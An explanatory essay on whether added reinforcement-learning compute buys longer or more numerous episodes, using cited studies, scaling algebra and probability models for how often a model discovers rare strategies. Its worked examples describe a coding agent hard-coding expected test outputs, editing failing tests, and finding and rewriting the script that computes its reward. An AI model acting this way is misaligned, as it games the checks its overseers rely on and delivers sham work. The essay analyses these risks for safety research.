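# Longer Episodes versus More Episodes as Reinforcement-Learning Compute Grows

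## How reinforcement learning spends compute on episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a system by having it attempt tasks, scoring each attempt, and making the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. It used to be a small final step. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an estimate by SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute (roughly, chip time). In that estimate, the share for reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55% between early 2024 and late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

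Every attempt uses compute, and longer attempts use more. A developer with ten times as much compute can have the model make ten times as many attempts, make each attempt ten times as long, or do something in between. This choice affects how much new behaviour the model can discover in training, because it learns from what it has tried.

### The training loop

Training starts from a prompt that states one task, such as a maths problem, or a bug report together with the buggy code. The model then produces an *episode*, one complete attempt from the prompt to the final score. Many papers call this a rollout or a trajectory, though trajectory more strictly means the sequence of text, actions and observations in the episode.

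A model writes one *token*, a word or piece of a word, at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the field's standard terms to language models, so each token is an action. The episode ends when the model generates a special end marker or reaches a length limit. Appending a token to the text involves no chance, so two answers to the same maths problem differ only because the model draws each token at random from a probability distribution.

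When the model acts as an agent with tools, an episode also has *turns*. In *SPROUT* (2026), a framework for training software agents, a turn consists of some reasoning and one or more tool calls from the model, followed by the environment's response. The coding agent in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) issues shell commands inside an isolated copy of the project for as many turns as fit into 262,144 tokens of context. The project's checks run once, after the episode ends.

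That closing check supplies the *outcome reward*, a single score for the whole episode. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with simple rules that scored whether the final answer was correct or the code passed its tests, and whether the response kept to the required format. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimates in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that early reasoning models learned from less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

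A raw score is hard to use by itself, because some tasks are easy and others hard. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets round this by comparison. The model produces several episodes from the same prompt, a *group*, and the algorithm measures each reward against the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

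Here $G$ is the number of episodes in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of episode $i$, std is the standard deviation, and $A_i$ is the episode's *advantage*. If one episode in a group of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the success gets an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26. With eight successes and eight failures, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so a success counts for more when it is rare in its group.

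The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that tokens in episodes with a positive advantage become more likely in their context, and tokens in episodes with a negative advantage become less likely. Every token in an episode gets the same advantage, whether it was decisive or filler. One round of sampling and updating is a *training step*, and the next step begins with the new weights. If all 16 episodes fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) calls this condition exploration stagnation.

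Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older alternative to GRPO, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate during an episode how well it is going. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two algorithms over more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally performed better when each update used few episodes. GRPO caught up as the batches grew, though it needed larger batches on longer and more complex tasks. Both algorithms require the model to generate the episodes first, which takes compute.

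### What the budget buys

The cost of generating episodes, the *sampling compute*, is a product of three factors:

**sampling compute = number of episodes × tokens per episode × cost per token**

The number of episodes is itself a product:

**number of episodes = prompts per step × group size × training steps**

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 32 prompts per step with 16 episodes per prompt, or 512 episodes per step and about 5.3 million over 10,400 steps. One training stage in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) used 64 prompts per step with 16 episodes per prompt, or 1,024 episodes per step, each up to 196,608 tokens long.

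*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split into prompts, group size and steps, but takes the number of episodes as a proxy for compute because nobody can reliably estimate in advance how many tokens a model will generate during training. It reports that counting tokens instead leads to similar advice on how to divide a budget. That is reassuring for the single-answer maths problems in the study, but less so for agents, whose episodes vary far more in length.

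Compute per token depends mainly on the size of the model. Wilhelm and Kao (2026) point out in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* that a larger model gets fewer episodes and fewer updates out of the same budget. Compute per token rises slowly during an episode, because the model has to process each new token in relation to all the text before it. An agent also uses compute to read what its tools return, which a count of generated tokens leaves out.

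Wilhelm and Kao divide the total compute into generating episodes, updating the weights and computing rewards. In their tests with a 3-billion-parameter model and rule-based rewards, the best runs often used around 72% of the compute for updates. But these runs sampled only two episodes per prompt, of at most 2,048 tokens each, so the share is probably different for agents that work for an hour. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of a large training system, generating episodes takes up most of the running time in agent training. Longer episodes also increase the compute needed for updates, because an update has to process the episodes' tokens again.

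### Why nobody sets the length in advance

A developer chooses the number of prompts per step, the group size and the number of steps. The developer can also cap episode length, but below the cap an answer ends when the model generates the end marker, and training changes how soon that happens. Yang and colleagues describe episode length as both an output of the model's behaviour and an influence on its training, a complication that classic reinforcement learning lacks.

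In the best-known case, R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training although DeepSeek gave no reward for length, presumably because longer reasoning more often reached the right answer. When DeepSeek raised the length cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. Developers can also discourage long answers. Yang and colleagues list several methods, including giving zero reward to any answer over a length limit and applying a penalty that grows with the number of tokens over the limit.

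For agents, episode length depends heavily on the task. Lambert reproduces figures from a million episodes in one day of a production run at Microsoft AI. Maths and science problems took one turn, general tool use 13, web research 89 and software engineering 249. Moving the training mix from maths towards software engineering therefore lengthens episodes, whether or not the model's behaviour changes. The mix can also shift during a run. In the *SWE-MILE* (2026) experiments, a software agent's episodes grew longer in the middle and later stages, mainly because the sampling scheme gave hard tasks more retries and hard tasks need more turns.

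Episodes often get longer during training, but they don't have to. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write programs with machine-checked proofs under a decaying reward that encouraged it to finish early. Its average episode shortened from 3.86 turns to 3.14, and its average turn from roughly 220 generated tokens to under 130. When length does grow steadily with training, the number of episodes grows roughly as the square root of compute.

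### The dispute over exploration

Some writers on AI risk fear that this training could teach a model to pursue reward by extreme means, such as tampering with the program that computes its score. A common reply is that updates use only tokens the model has actually generated, so they can't reinforce tampering that never occurs in an episode, however much reward it would have earned. On this view, exploration limits which strategies a model finds, and it probably won't find one that requires a long run of unlikely actions.

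Experiments on hard problems give this view some support. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained models on a graph-search task that the starting model never solved. Denser rewards, incentives for diversity and finer credit assignment all failed to get learning started. *POPE* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems it mostly could not solve. Encouraging more varied tokens left the model with no correct answer in eight attempts on about the same share of problems as ordinary training did.

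Training can also strengthen behaviour that a model has not yet sampled on a task, because all of its behaviour runs through the same weights and an update on one task can change what it samples on another. Prakash and Buvanesh eventually got their model to solve the hard task by adding easier examples to the training set. How far such transfer reaches is unclear, because in the *POPE* experiments, strategies from easy problems did not guide learning on hard ones. A language model also starts reinforcement learning with behaviour learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of text about cheating, loopholes and rewards, so some strategies that look exotic may have a fair chance of appearing from the first step.

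Those who expect extreme strategies anyway can point to the growth of compute. A behaviour that appears once in a million episodes will probably be missing from a run of a hundred thousand, but will very likely appear in a run of ten million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and will grow perhaps 2.5-fold a year up to 2027 if the company's internal forecast holds. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning has taken a larger share of total compute. If the number of samples grows at anything like that rate, a limit on exploration that held for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

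The rejoinder is that much of the new compute goes into making episodes longer. In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord argues that most of the gains from reinforcement learning come from letting models make productive use of longer chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before an answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) fairly objects that the data on this kind of scaling are thin. But the rejoinder requires only that episodes lengthen as budgets grow, not that longer reasoning produces most of the gains, because if episodes lengthen, a hundredfold budget yields fewer than a hundred times as many of them.

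That may slow the discovery of new strategies, but the number of attempts isn't the only factor. A long episode also gives the model more chances to do something unusual.

### Episodes, tokens and decision points

A coding agent might fix a bug in 40 turns of 500 tokens each. It opens files, runs the program, comes to suspect one function, edits it, and runs the tests until they pass. Together, these turns make up one episode of 20,000 tokens. Most of the tokens involve little choice. Once the agent has typed the first half of a file name, for example, the second half is close to certain. But in a few places the agent could have acted differently, such as by starting with another file, silencing the error message without repairing the cause, or editing the tests. A *decision point* is a place where a different choice would change the substance of what happens next, not just the wording. This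 episode might have five decision points or fifteen, depending on how finely one distinguishes them.

With twice the compute, the agent can either attempt the bug again from the beginning or work on a harder bug for 80 turns. Both options use 40,000 tokens, but the first gives two episodes and the second gives one. The number of episodes matters for learning because the agent gets one score per episode and because a fresh start is free of earlier mistakes. In the longer episode, an agent that settles on the wrong file at turn 3 may spend the next 77 turns on the consequences.

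For some strategies, however, the 80-turn episode may offer just as many opportunities. A model can have an opportunity to edit the tests each time they fail, and they may fail a dozen times in one long episode or six times in each of two short ones. Decision points seem closest to what the dispute is about, but they are the hardest to count because logs don't mark them and a choice that is decisive for one strategy can be irrelevant to another.

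Even episodes, which look like the clearest unit, can overlap in some training systems. *SPROUT* can return an agent to a saved state in the middle of an earlier attempt and let it continue differently. If the coding agent goes back to turn 25 and finishes the job another way, the developer gets a second ending and a second score by running only 15 more turns. These would count as two episodes, although they share their first 25 turns, including any mistakes.

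## How growth in length slows growth in the number of episodes

Suppose that episodes get longer as training goes on, and that the length of the $n$-th episode is $an^k$ tokens. Here $a$ sets the scale and $k$ sets how quickly length grows. All $N$ episodes of the run together then contain about

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} a n^k \approx \frac{a}{k+1} N^{k+1}$$

tokens. If every token costs the same, sampling compute $C$ grows as $N^{k+1}$, so the number of episodes grows as $C^{1/(k+1)}$. With $k = 0$, length stays fixed and all the extra compute buys extra episodes. With $k = 1$, length grows in a straight line and the number of episodes grows as the square root of compute.

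| $k$ | Episodes from 100 times the compute | Length of each episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times as many | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 21.5 times as many | 4.6 times as long |
| 1 | 10 times as many | 10 times as long |
| 2 | 4.6 times as many | 21.5 times as long |

The two factors in each row multiply to 100, because every extra token goes either into another episode or into a longer one.

Toby Ord worked out the case $k = 1$ in an online discussion of his essay on how reinforcement learning scales. In a chart he had noticed, R1-Zero's answers lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over what he took to be 8,000 episodes, a gain of roughly one token per episode. At that rate, a hundred times as much compute would allow only ten times as many episodes. A commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob gave the general rule that growth in length with exponent $k$ worsens the scaling exponent by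 a factor of $k + 1$.

The chart's axis counts training steps, and R1-Zero completed 512 episodes in each step, so length grew by about one token per 512 episodes. This changes $a$ but not the exponent $k$, because a length that rises in proportion to the number of steps also rises in proportion to the number of episodes. The exponent would change only if DeepSeek had varied the number of episodes per step during training.

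The starting length matters more. Suppose a run's episodes begin at 500 tokens and gain one token per step. After 100 steps, most of the compute has gone to the original 500 tokens, and 100 times the compute would extend the run to about 29 times as many steps. After 8,000 steps, the same increase would give only about 10.5 times as many. The square root is a good approximation only once episodes have grown by much more than their starting length.

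Findings from one run may also not carry over to the next generation of models, because a developer with a bigger budget may choose different tasks, start from a model that already writes long answers, or cap episode length. Jacob mentioned controlling episode length as a possible remedy, but thought developers would have less reason to do so when they are short of training data than when they are short of compute.

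The performance of large models might provide an estimate of $k$. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared two curves that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1 on AIME, a maths competition. A hundredfold increase in the compute spent on answering raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the training compute. Accuracy therefore rose about half as fast with the logarithm of training compute as with the logarithm of answering compute. This would follow if accuracy rose just as fast with the logarithm of the number of training steps as with that of answering compute, and the number of steps grew as the square root of training compute. Ord tentatively suggested a similar explanation in the online discussion.

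The match could easily be a coincidence. Epoch AI objects that Ord read his slopes off a few data points, and that many details that affect such curves are not public. It also points to a much smaller-scale study in which a different algorithm more than doubled GRPO's slope. If a better algorithm can change the slope that much, a slope of one half is poor evidence that $k$ equals 1.

### Growth from year to year

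For successive generations of models, it is easier to work with growth rates:

**yearly growth in episodes = yearly growth in sampling compute ÷ yearly growth in episode length**

If sampling compute quadruples in a year and episodes double in length, the number of episodes doubles, as it would with $k = 1$. But in this version, the number of episodes falls if length grows faster than compute. The power law rules this out for any positive $k$.

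Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on the length of research-engineering tasks that models can complete. That length, measured by the time a human would need, has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If training episodes lengthened at the same rate, sampling compute would have to grow 3.3-fold a year just to keep the number of episodes constant.

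Human hours do not convert to tokens at a fixed rate, however, because models need fewer tokens for a given task as they improve. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to reach about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. The cost fell only about threefold, because each token from the newer model was more expensive. More broadly, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

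Epoch AI's argument is about the price of using models, but it also applies to training. A developer that kept training on the same tasks could run many more episodes each year. But developers mostly move on to harder tasks, because a model learns little from tasks it nearly always solves. Episodes then get longer if task difficulty rises faster than the models become more concise, which can't be determined from the arithmetic alone.

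### Attention, reading and waiting

The derivation gives every token the same cost and counts only the tokens that the model generates. Both simplifications flatter long agent episodes.

Attention, the operation that relates each new token to the text before it, takes steadily more compute per token as an episode goes on, so its total over $L$ tokens is proportional to $L^2$. If attention dominated, total compute would grow as $N^{2k+1}$, and with $k = 1$ a hundredfold increase in compute would allow 4.6 times as many episodes instead of 10. This is a limiting case, because in shorter episodes the fixed compute per token dominates, and many recent models use forms of attention that skip most of the earlier text. Memory is a further constraint. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that generating long text is expensive because the chips spend much of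 their time fetching data. Longer episodes also take up more memory, so fewer fit on each chip.

An agent's episode includes the text it reads as well as the text it writes. In the search agents that *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) examined, tool results made up over 85% of the tokens. *TurnCost* (2026) analysed 207,489 coding-agent trajectories and found that the median tool result was under 300 tokens, with very large logs in only about the top 1%. But a typical run had between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the model and the software around it, and a hundred results of 300 tokens add up to 30,000 tokens. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) replaced a coding agent's older tool results with placeholders, which roughly halved the cost per task in several set-ups, with no consistent loss in the share of tasks solved.

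Reading a token takes less computing time than writing one, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once but must generate new ones in sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that reading a token takes a fifth as much time. An agent that reads six tokens for every one it writes would then use 2.2 times as much computing time as its generated tokens alone require, and the same computing budget would cover fewer than half as many episodes. This need not change the exponent. If the ratio of reading to writing stays the same as episodes lengthen, the number of episodes is lower at every budget but grows at the same rate. The drop happens once, when a developer moves from maths problems to tool use. Growth slows only if longer episodes involve more reading per token written, or if the system reprocesses the whole history at every turn. Most systems avoid this reprocessing by storing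 earlier results.

Waiting uses up chip time even when the chips calculate nothing. An agent may pause for minutes while a test suite runs. If a training system updates the model only after every episode in a batch has ended, it must also wait for the slowest one. If the average episode takes 20 minutes and the slowest takes 60, chips that get no new work in the meantime are idle for an average of two-thirds of the step. Longer tasks probably make this worse by widening the gap between quick and slow episodes. A developer can start new episodes before the old ones finish, but then some of the data comes from an outdated version of the model. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reinforcement learning on language models is very sensitive to such outdated data.

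### At most one bit per episode

Longer episodes also dilute the feedback. If a model passes a task with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit at $p = 0.5$, when the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss. At a pass rate of 10% it is 0.47 bits, at 1% it is 0.08, and at 0.1% about 0.01. Information per token is $H(p)/L$, so if the pass rate stays the same, doubling the length halves it.

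In *bits per sample*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expresses the information gained per unit of compute as samples per unit of compute multiplied by bits per sample. Longer episodes reduce the first factor, and a pass rate far from 50% reduces the second. Harder tasks can easily reduce both.

Ord's figures, in his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cover only the effect of length. He bases his estimate of less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models on DeepSeek's R1. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, and a later release used about 23,000. For long agent tasks, he starts from a test in which METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million input and output tokens per task. He guesses that about 1 million of these were output, which gives less than one bit per million generated tokens. By comparison, pretraining supplies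 at most about 16 bits per token at the start and, by his estimate, still about 3 near the end.

Over a whole run, the most information that rewards can provide grows only as fast as the number of episodes. R1-Zero's 5.3 million episodes could have provided at most 5.3 million bits, about 660 kilobytes. LoRA leaves a model's weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this calculation to explain why reinforcement learning on maths problems worked as well with a very small LoRA as with training of the full model. In one test, LoRA added only 3 million weights to a model of 8 billion, and the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. The finding fits the idea that reinforcement learning has little information to store. But it comes from maths problems with fairly short answers, and a model might also need few additional weights because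 the change in behaviour was small.

An episode may provide even less than one bit. *sft v rl* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which the information from a group of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. But a developer doesn't have to use a single pass-or-fail score. A coding task with ten tests has eleven possible scores, which could carry up to about 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

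*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) describes a scheme that gives partial credit and discourages length. The model answers several problems in one episode under a shared token limit, and its reward is the fraction it gets right. With four problems there are five possible rewards, so the reward carries up to 2.3 bits of information. Extra reasoning on one problem raises the expected reward if it makes a correct answer more likely, unless it uses up the tokens needed for a later problem. This gives the model a reason to be brief where that doesn't reduce accuracy, without a direct penalty on every token.

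Partial credit of this kind raises the ceiling by a fixed factor but doesn't change the trend. To offset longer episodes, the number of separately scored parts would have to grow with episode length. Rewards for individual tokens or reasoning steps could do that in principle, so *sft v rl* treats the one-bit limit as a design choice. But *bits per sample* notes, citing DeepSeek's experience, that useful rewards for intermediate steps have been hard to build for language models.

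A more basic objection is that some bits are more useful than others. Ord accepts that success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to it, while much of the text on the internet is of little use to anyone. He suspects that scarce information does more to limit how broadly a model improves than how well it does on its training tasks. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* goes further, arguing that almost all the information in pretraining is noise for any one task, whereas all the information in the reward is relevant. It notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. It also says that reinforcement learning works only when the desired behaviour is already close to what the model does, and that pretraining has so far made exploration mostly unnecessary for language models.

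That matters for rare strategies, because $H(p)$ is an average. If a strategy succeeds once in a thousand episodes and all the other episodes fail, the average episode carries about 0.01 bits, but the one success carries about 10. A lucky episode can therefore change the model's behaviour a lot even when the information rate is low, but only once that episode has occurred.

### What a count of episodes leaves out

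With $k = 1$, a hundredfold budget gives ten times as many episodes, each ten times as long. Exploration therefore grows tenfold if measured in episodes and a hundredfold if measured in tokens. The algebra gives no reason to prefer either measure.

*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) measures how many distinct reasoning states a model reaches within one episode and shows that the episode's length sets an upper limit on this number. A model that stops early cannot explore much, however many times it starts again. A long episode doesn't guarantee more exploration, though, since a model can fill it by repeating itself. The paper also argues that very long episodes are exponentially unlikely to arise by chance, so a developer who wants them may have to reward length.

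Some episodes also add more variety than others. If training has made a model's choices nearly deterministic, a thousand attempts at the same problem may contain little more variety than ten, while a hundred attempts at a hundred different problems may contain a great deal. The exponent $1/(k+1)$ is the same in both cases.

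## Probability models of finding a rare behaviour

A hundredfold increase in compute can give ten times or a hundred times as much exploration, depending on what the model has to do to produce the new behaviour. Consider two runs with 10 million decision points each. Run A has 1 million episodes of 10 decision points, and run B has 10,000 episodes of 1,000. Assume for now that decision points are independent, meaning that the chance of an unusual choice is the same at every point, whatever the model did earlier in the episode. Assume also that training doesn't change this chance during the run.

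### Four kinds of strategy

Some strategies depend on a single choice at the start of an episode, so a run's chance of finding them depends on how many episodes it has, not how long they are. For example, before opening any file, a coding agent might decide to write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. If it does this in 1 of every 100,000 episodes, run A will contain 10 examples on average and run B will contain 0.1. Run A is almost certain to contain at least one, while run B has a chance of less than 10%. The 999 later decision points in each of run B's episodes don't raise that chance, because the agent has already made the choice.

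Other strategies, such as editing a failing test, can begin at any time. If the chance of such an edit is one in a million at each decision point, both runs will contain 10 on average, so the total number of decision points is the right thing to count.

A more elaborate strategy might take three unusual steps. The agent finds the script that computes its score, later discovers that it can write to that file, and later still changes it. Suppose that each step has a chance of 1 in 10,000 at any point, and that ordinary work can come in between. An episode with 10 decision points has 120 ways to place three steps in order, and an episode with 1,000 has about 166 million. Run A should then contain about 0.00012 complete sequences and run B about 1.7. For $m$ steps, each with chance $q$, the expected number in $N$ episodes of $D$ decision points is

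$$N \binom{D}{m} q^m \approx \frac{N (Dq)^m}{m!}$$

where the approximation holds if $D$ is much larger than $m$. Episode length enters with the power $m$ and the number of episodes only with the power 1, so for such strategies one long episode is worth more than many short ones with the same total length.

A strategy's length can also make it less likely to succeed. If a strategy works only when all $D$ choices are right, and each is right with probability $r$, it succeeds with probability $r^D$. With $r = 0.99$, about 90% of run A's episodes succeed, while the expected number of successes across all of run B is 0.43. The comparison is a little unfair, because a strategy of 1,000 choices would not fit into run A's episodes, but it shows how quickly the chance of success falls with length. Raising $r$ from 0.99 to 0.995 makes 1,000 right choices in a row about 150 times as likely, which helps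 more than making 100 times as many attempts. An agent that can notice and undo its mistakes also does better than $r^D$.

The last column of the table applies this to $k = 1$ with ten times as many episodes, each ten times as long, assuming that the number of decision points grows in proportion to episode length.

| What the strategy needs | Run A | Run B | Effect of a hundredfold budget |
|---|---|---|---|
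| One choice at the start | 10 | 0.1 | 10 times as many |
| One departure at any point | 10 | 10 | 100 times as many |
| Three departures in order | 0.00012 | 1.7 | about 10,000 times as many |
| Every choice right ($r = 0.99$) | about 904,000 | 0.43 | less than 10 times as many, often fewer than before |

The square-root slowdown in the number of episodes therefore has its full effect on discovery only for strategies that the model must choose at the start of an episode. If the model can assemble a strategy piece by piece during an episode, longer episodes more than compensate for the slowdown, at least if the choices are independent.

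### When choices depend on one another

A language model that has settled on a plan tends to keep to it, so many of its later choices depend on an early one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this dependence in a mathematical model of how language models answer maths and coding problems. The language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list, then uses it to work out an answer. If this is right, each answer contains one important choice, near the beginning, and making the answer longer does not help the search among strategies. This probably describes single-answer problems better than agent tasks, where a failed test or an unexpected file can prompt a new plan.

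How much dependence matters varies with the strategy. It makes no difference to a choice at the start, because each episode has only one.

When a departure can happen at any point, dependence between points in the same episode leaves the average number of examples unchanged but concentrates them in fewer episodes. Suppose the agent edits tests in only 1 of every 100,000 episodes, but in such an episode does so at about every tenth decision point. The overall rate is still one in a million per point, and both runs still average 10 edits. But run A's edits are spread over six or seven episodes on average, while run B has a 90% chance of containing none. If the examples are bunched enough, the chance of finding one again depends mainly on the number of episodes.

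Dependence also shrinks the advantage of long episodes for strategies with several steps. An agent that has found the scoring script may be much more likely to look at its permissions. If the second and third steps each have a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has happened, run A completes the sequence in about 85 episodes and run B in about 930. Both numbers are far higher than before, but run B's advantage falls from a factor of about 14,000 to about 11.

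When every choice in an episode must be right, dependence between choices makes success more likely. If half the episodes start from a sound plan, with $r = 0.999$, and half from a poor one, with $r = 0.981$, the average is still 0.99, but run B can expect about 1,840 successes instead of 0.43, nearly all from the sound plan. Computing $r^D$ from the average $r$ therefore greatly underestimates the chance of success for a model whose mistakes cluster in certain episodes.

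### From sampling a behaviour to strengthening it

The calculations so far cover only how often the model produces a behaviour, but training must also strengthen the behaviour for it to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to follow traits during the training of small language models. The equation relates the change in a trait's average level to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, which in training depends on reward. Traits that correlated with reward became more common, and the equation tracked their rise closely. A trait couldn't change if none of the possible responses displayed it, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

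The formula also shows why rare traits increase slowly at first. If a trait is present in a share $p$ of responses, and responses with it earn $\Delta$ more reward on average, the covariance is $p(1-p)\Delta$, which is tiny when the trait is rare and zero when it never appears. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends the point to a model's motivations, arguing that exploration determines which of them the reward function evaluates.

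Once the model has produced a rare strategy, the wait for the next example depends on how much the update raised the strategy's probability. Suppose the first example takes $W$ episodes on average and each success multiplies the probability by $f$. The expected waits are then $W$, $W/f$, $W/f^2$ and so on, which add up to $Wf/(f-1)$. If each success doubles the probability, the strategy becomes common after about $2W$ episodes, half of which are spent waiting for the first example. If each success multiplies it by only 1.1, the total is $11W$. Updates on other episodes may also erase the gain before the next success, in which case isolated successes would help much less.

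The strategy must also lead to success to be reinforced. GRPO gives every choice in an episode the same advantage, so a departure that ruins the episode becomes less likely even if it was a promising idea. Each run can expect 10 test edits. Suppose that an edit does nothing by itself, so all the other choices still have to be right. With $r = 0.99$, run A can expect about nine of its edits to end in success, while run B can expect 0.0004 successful edits. The two runs would therefore reinforce the behaviour by very different amounts, even though they sample it equally often.

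But an edit that makes the tests pass regardless of the code would earn the reward even if the other 999 choices were poor. The $r^D$ penalty on honest long solutions doesn't apply to such a shortcut. The shortcut is also reinforced most where honest attempts fail, because a success gets more weight when it is rare in its group. Training on long, very hard tasks might therefore strengthen rare shortcuts more than training on easy ones, even if the shortcuts occur equally often in both.

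A rare strategy that works only as well as a common one may never become common through training. In the probability model by Cheng and colleagues, a language model trained without a penalty for drifting from its starting point eventually uses only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. They found some of this narrowing in experiments comparing Qwen3-14B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on maths, using 240 questions and 16 responses per question from each model. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 responses to the same question. In one coding problem, all 16 original responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search.

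Most of these strategies probably weren't new. A strategy the original model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. The finding is consistent with training that makes some uncommon strategies common and drops others.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, explains that longer episodes also make training harder because one final reward changes more decisions at once without revealing which one mattered. The consequences of a choice in the first turn may also appear only many turns later. According to the survey, the noise in the updates also depends on how the choices vary together and on the baseline against which the algorithm compares each reward, so it does not grow with length by a fixed formula. The survey cites a study in which agents with only a final reward fell into repeating safe behaviour, and treats this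 as evidence of one way training can fail rather than a general law.

### Results from learning theory

Learning theorists have studied how the difficulty of a task grows with its *horizon*, the number of actions in an episode. Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes a learner needs must grow at least as fast as some power of the horizon, even if the total reward in an episode never exceeds 1. Wang, Du and colleagues refuted this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). They gave an algorithm that needs a number of episodes growing only logarithmically with the horizon.

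The algorithm can do this because long episodes contain more data. Each step samples what happens after an action in a given state. The algorithm can string these samples together to simulate complete episodes of strategies it has never tried, and it runs new episodes only when it lacks the samples for a simulation.

The result is of little use for language models because the number of episodes in the bound grows with the fifth power of the number of states. If a state is all the text so far, the number of possible states grows exponentially with length, and the same state almost never comes up twice, so there is little to reuse. The theorem would be more relevant if one could treat many different texts as the same state, but GRPO does not do this explicitly.

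Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, start from the worst case. If there are $A$ possible actions at each of $T$ steps and only one exact sequence earns a reward, a learner may have to try about half of the $A^T$ sequences. This is the requirement that every choice be right, with $r = 1/A$. Real tasks are often far easier, and the paper tries to explain why with a simple algorithm. The algorithm tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions, completes each one $m$ times by acting at random, and averages the rewards. It then takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from there. This uses $T^2 A^H$ steps, where

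$$H = k + \log_A m$$

For the best choice of $k$ and $m$, $H$ is the *effective horizon*. It replaces the full length of the episode in the exponent.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effective horizon on 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen levels and small grid worlds. Estimates based on it had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed to find the best policy, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case estimate. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ steps, but PPO succeeded in fewer than 1.5 million.

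Delaying the reward to the end of the episode does not by itself lengthen the effective horizon. If each correct action adds a point to a final total, a correct first action raises the average score even when the learner acts at random afterwards, so the learner can improve one action at a time. If the reward is pass-or-fail and only one exact sequence of actions passes, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. A coding agent's effective horizon is usually between these two cases, because many different fixes pass the tests and the agent can recover from some mistakes.

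The behaviour used to complete the episodes doesn't have to be random either. In 82 of the environments, the effective horizon predicted how starting PPO from a pre-trained policy would change the amount of experience it needed. This setup is closer to that of a language model, and the result suggests that a strategy's distance from the model's usual behaviour matters more than the number of turns in the task. However, the theory leaves out generalisation, and a language model can apply what it learns in one situation to a similar one.

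How far a strategy is from the starting model's behaviour is the subject of Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They use the *coverage coefficient*,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

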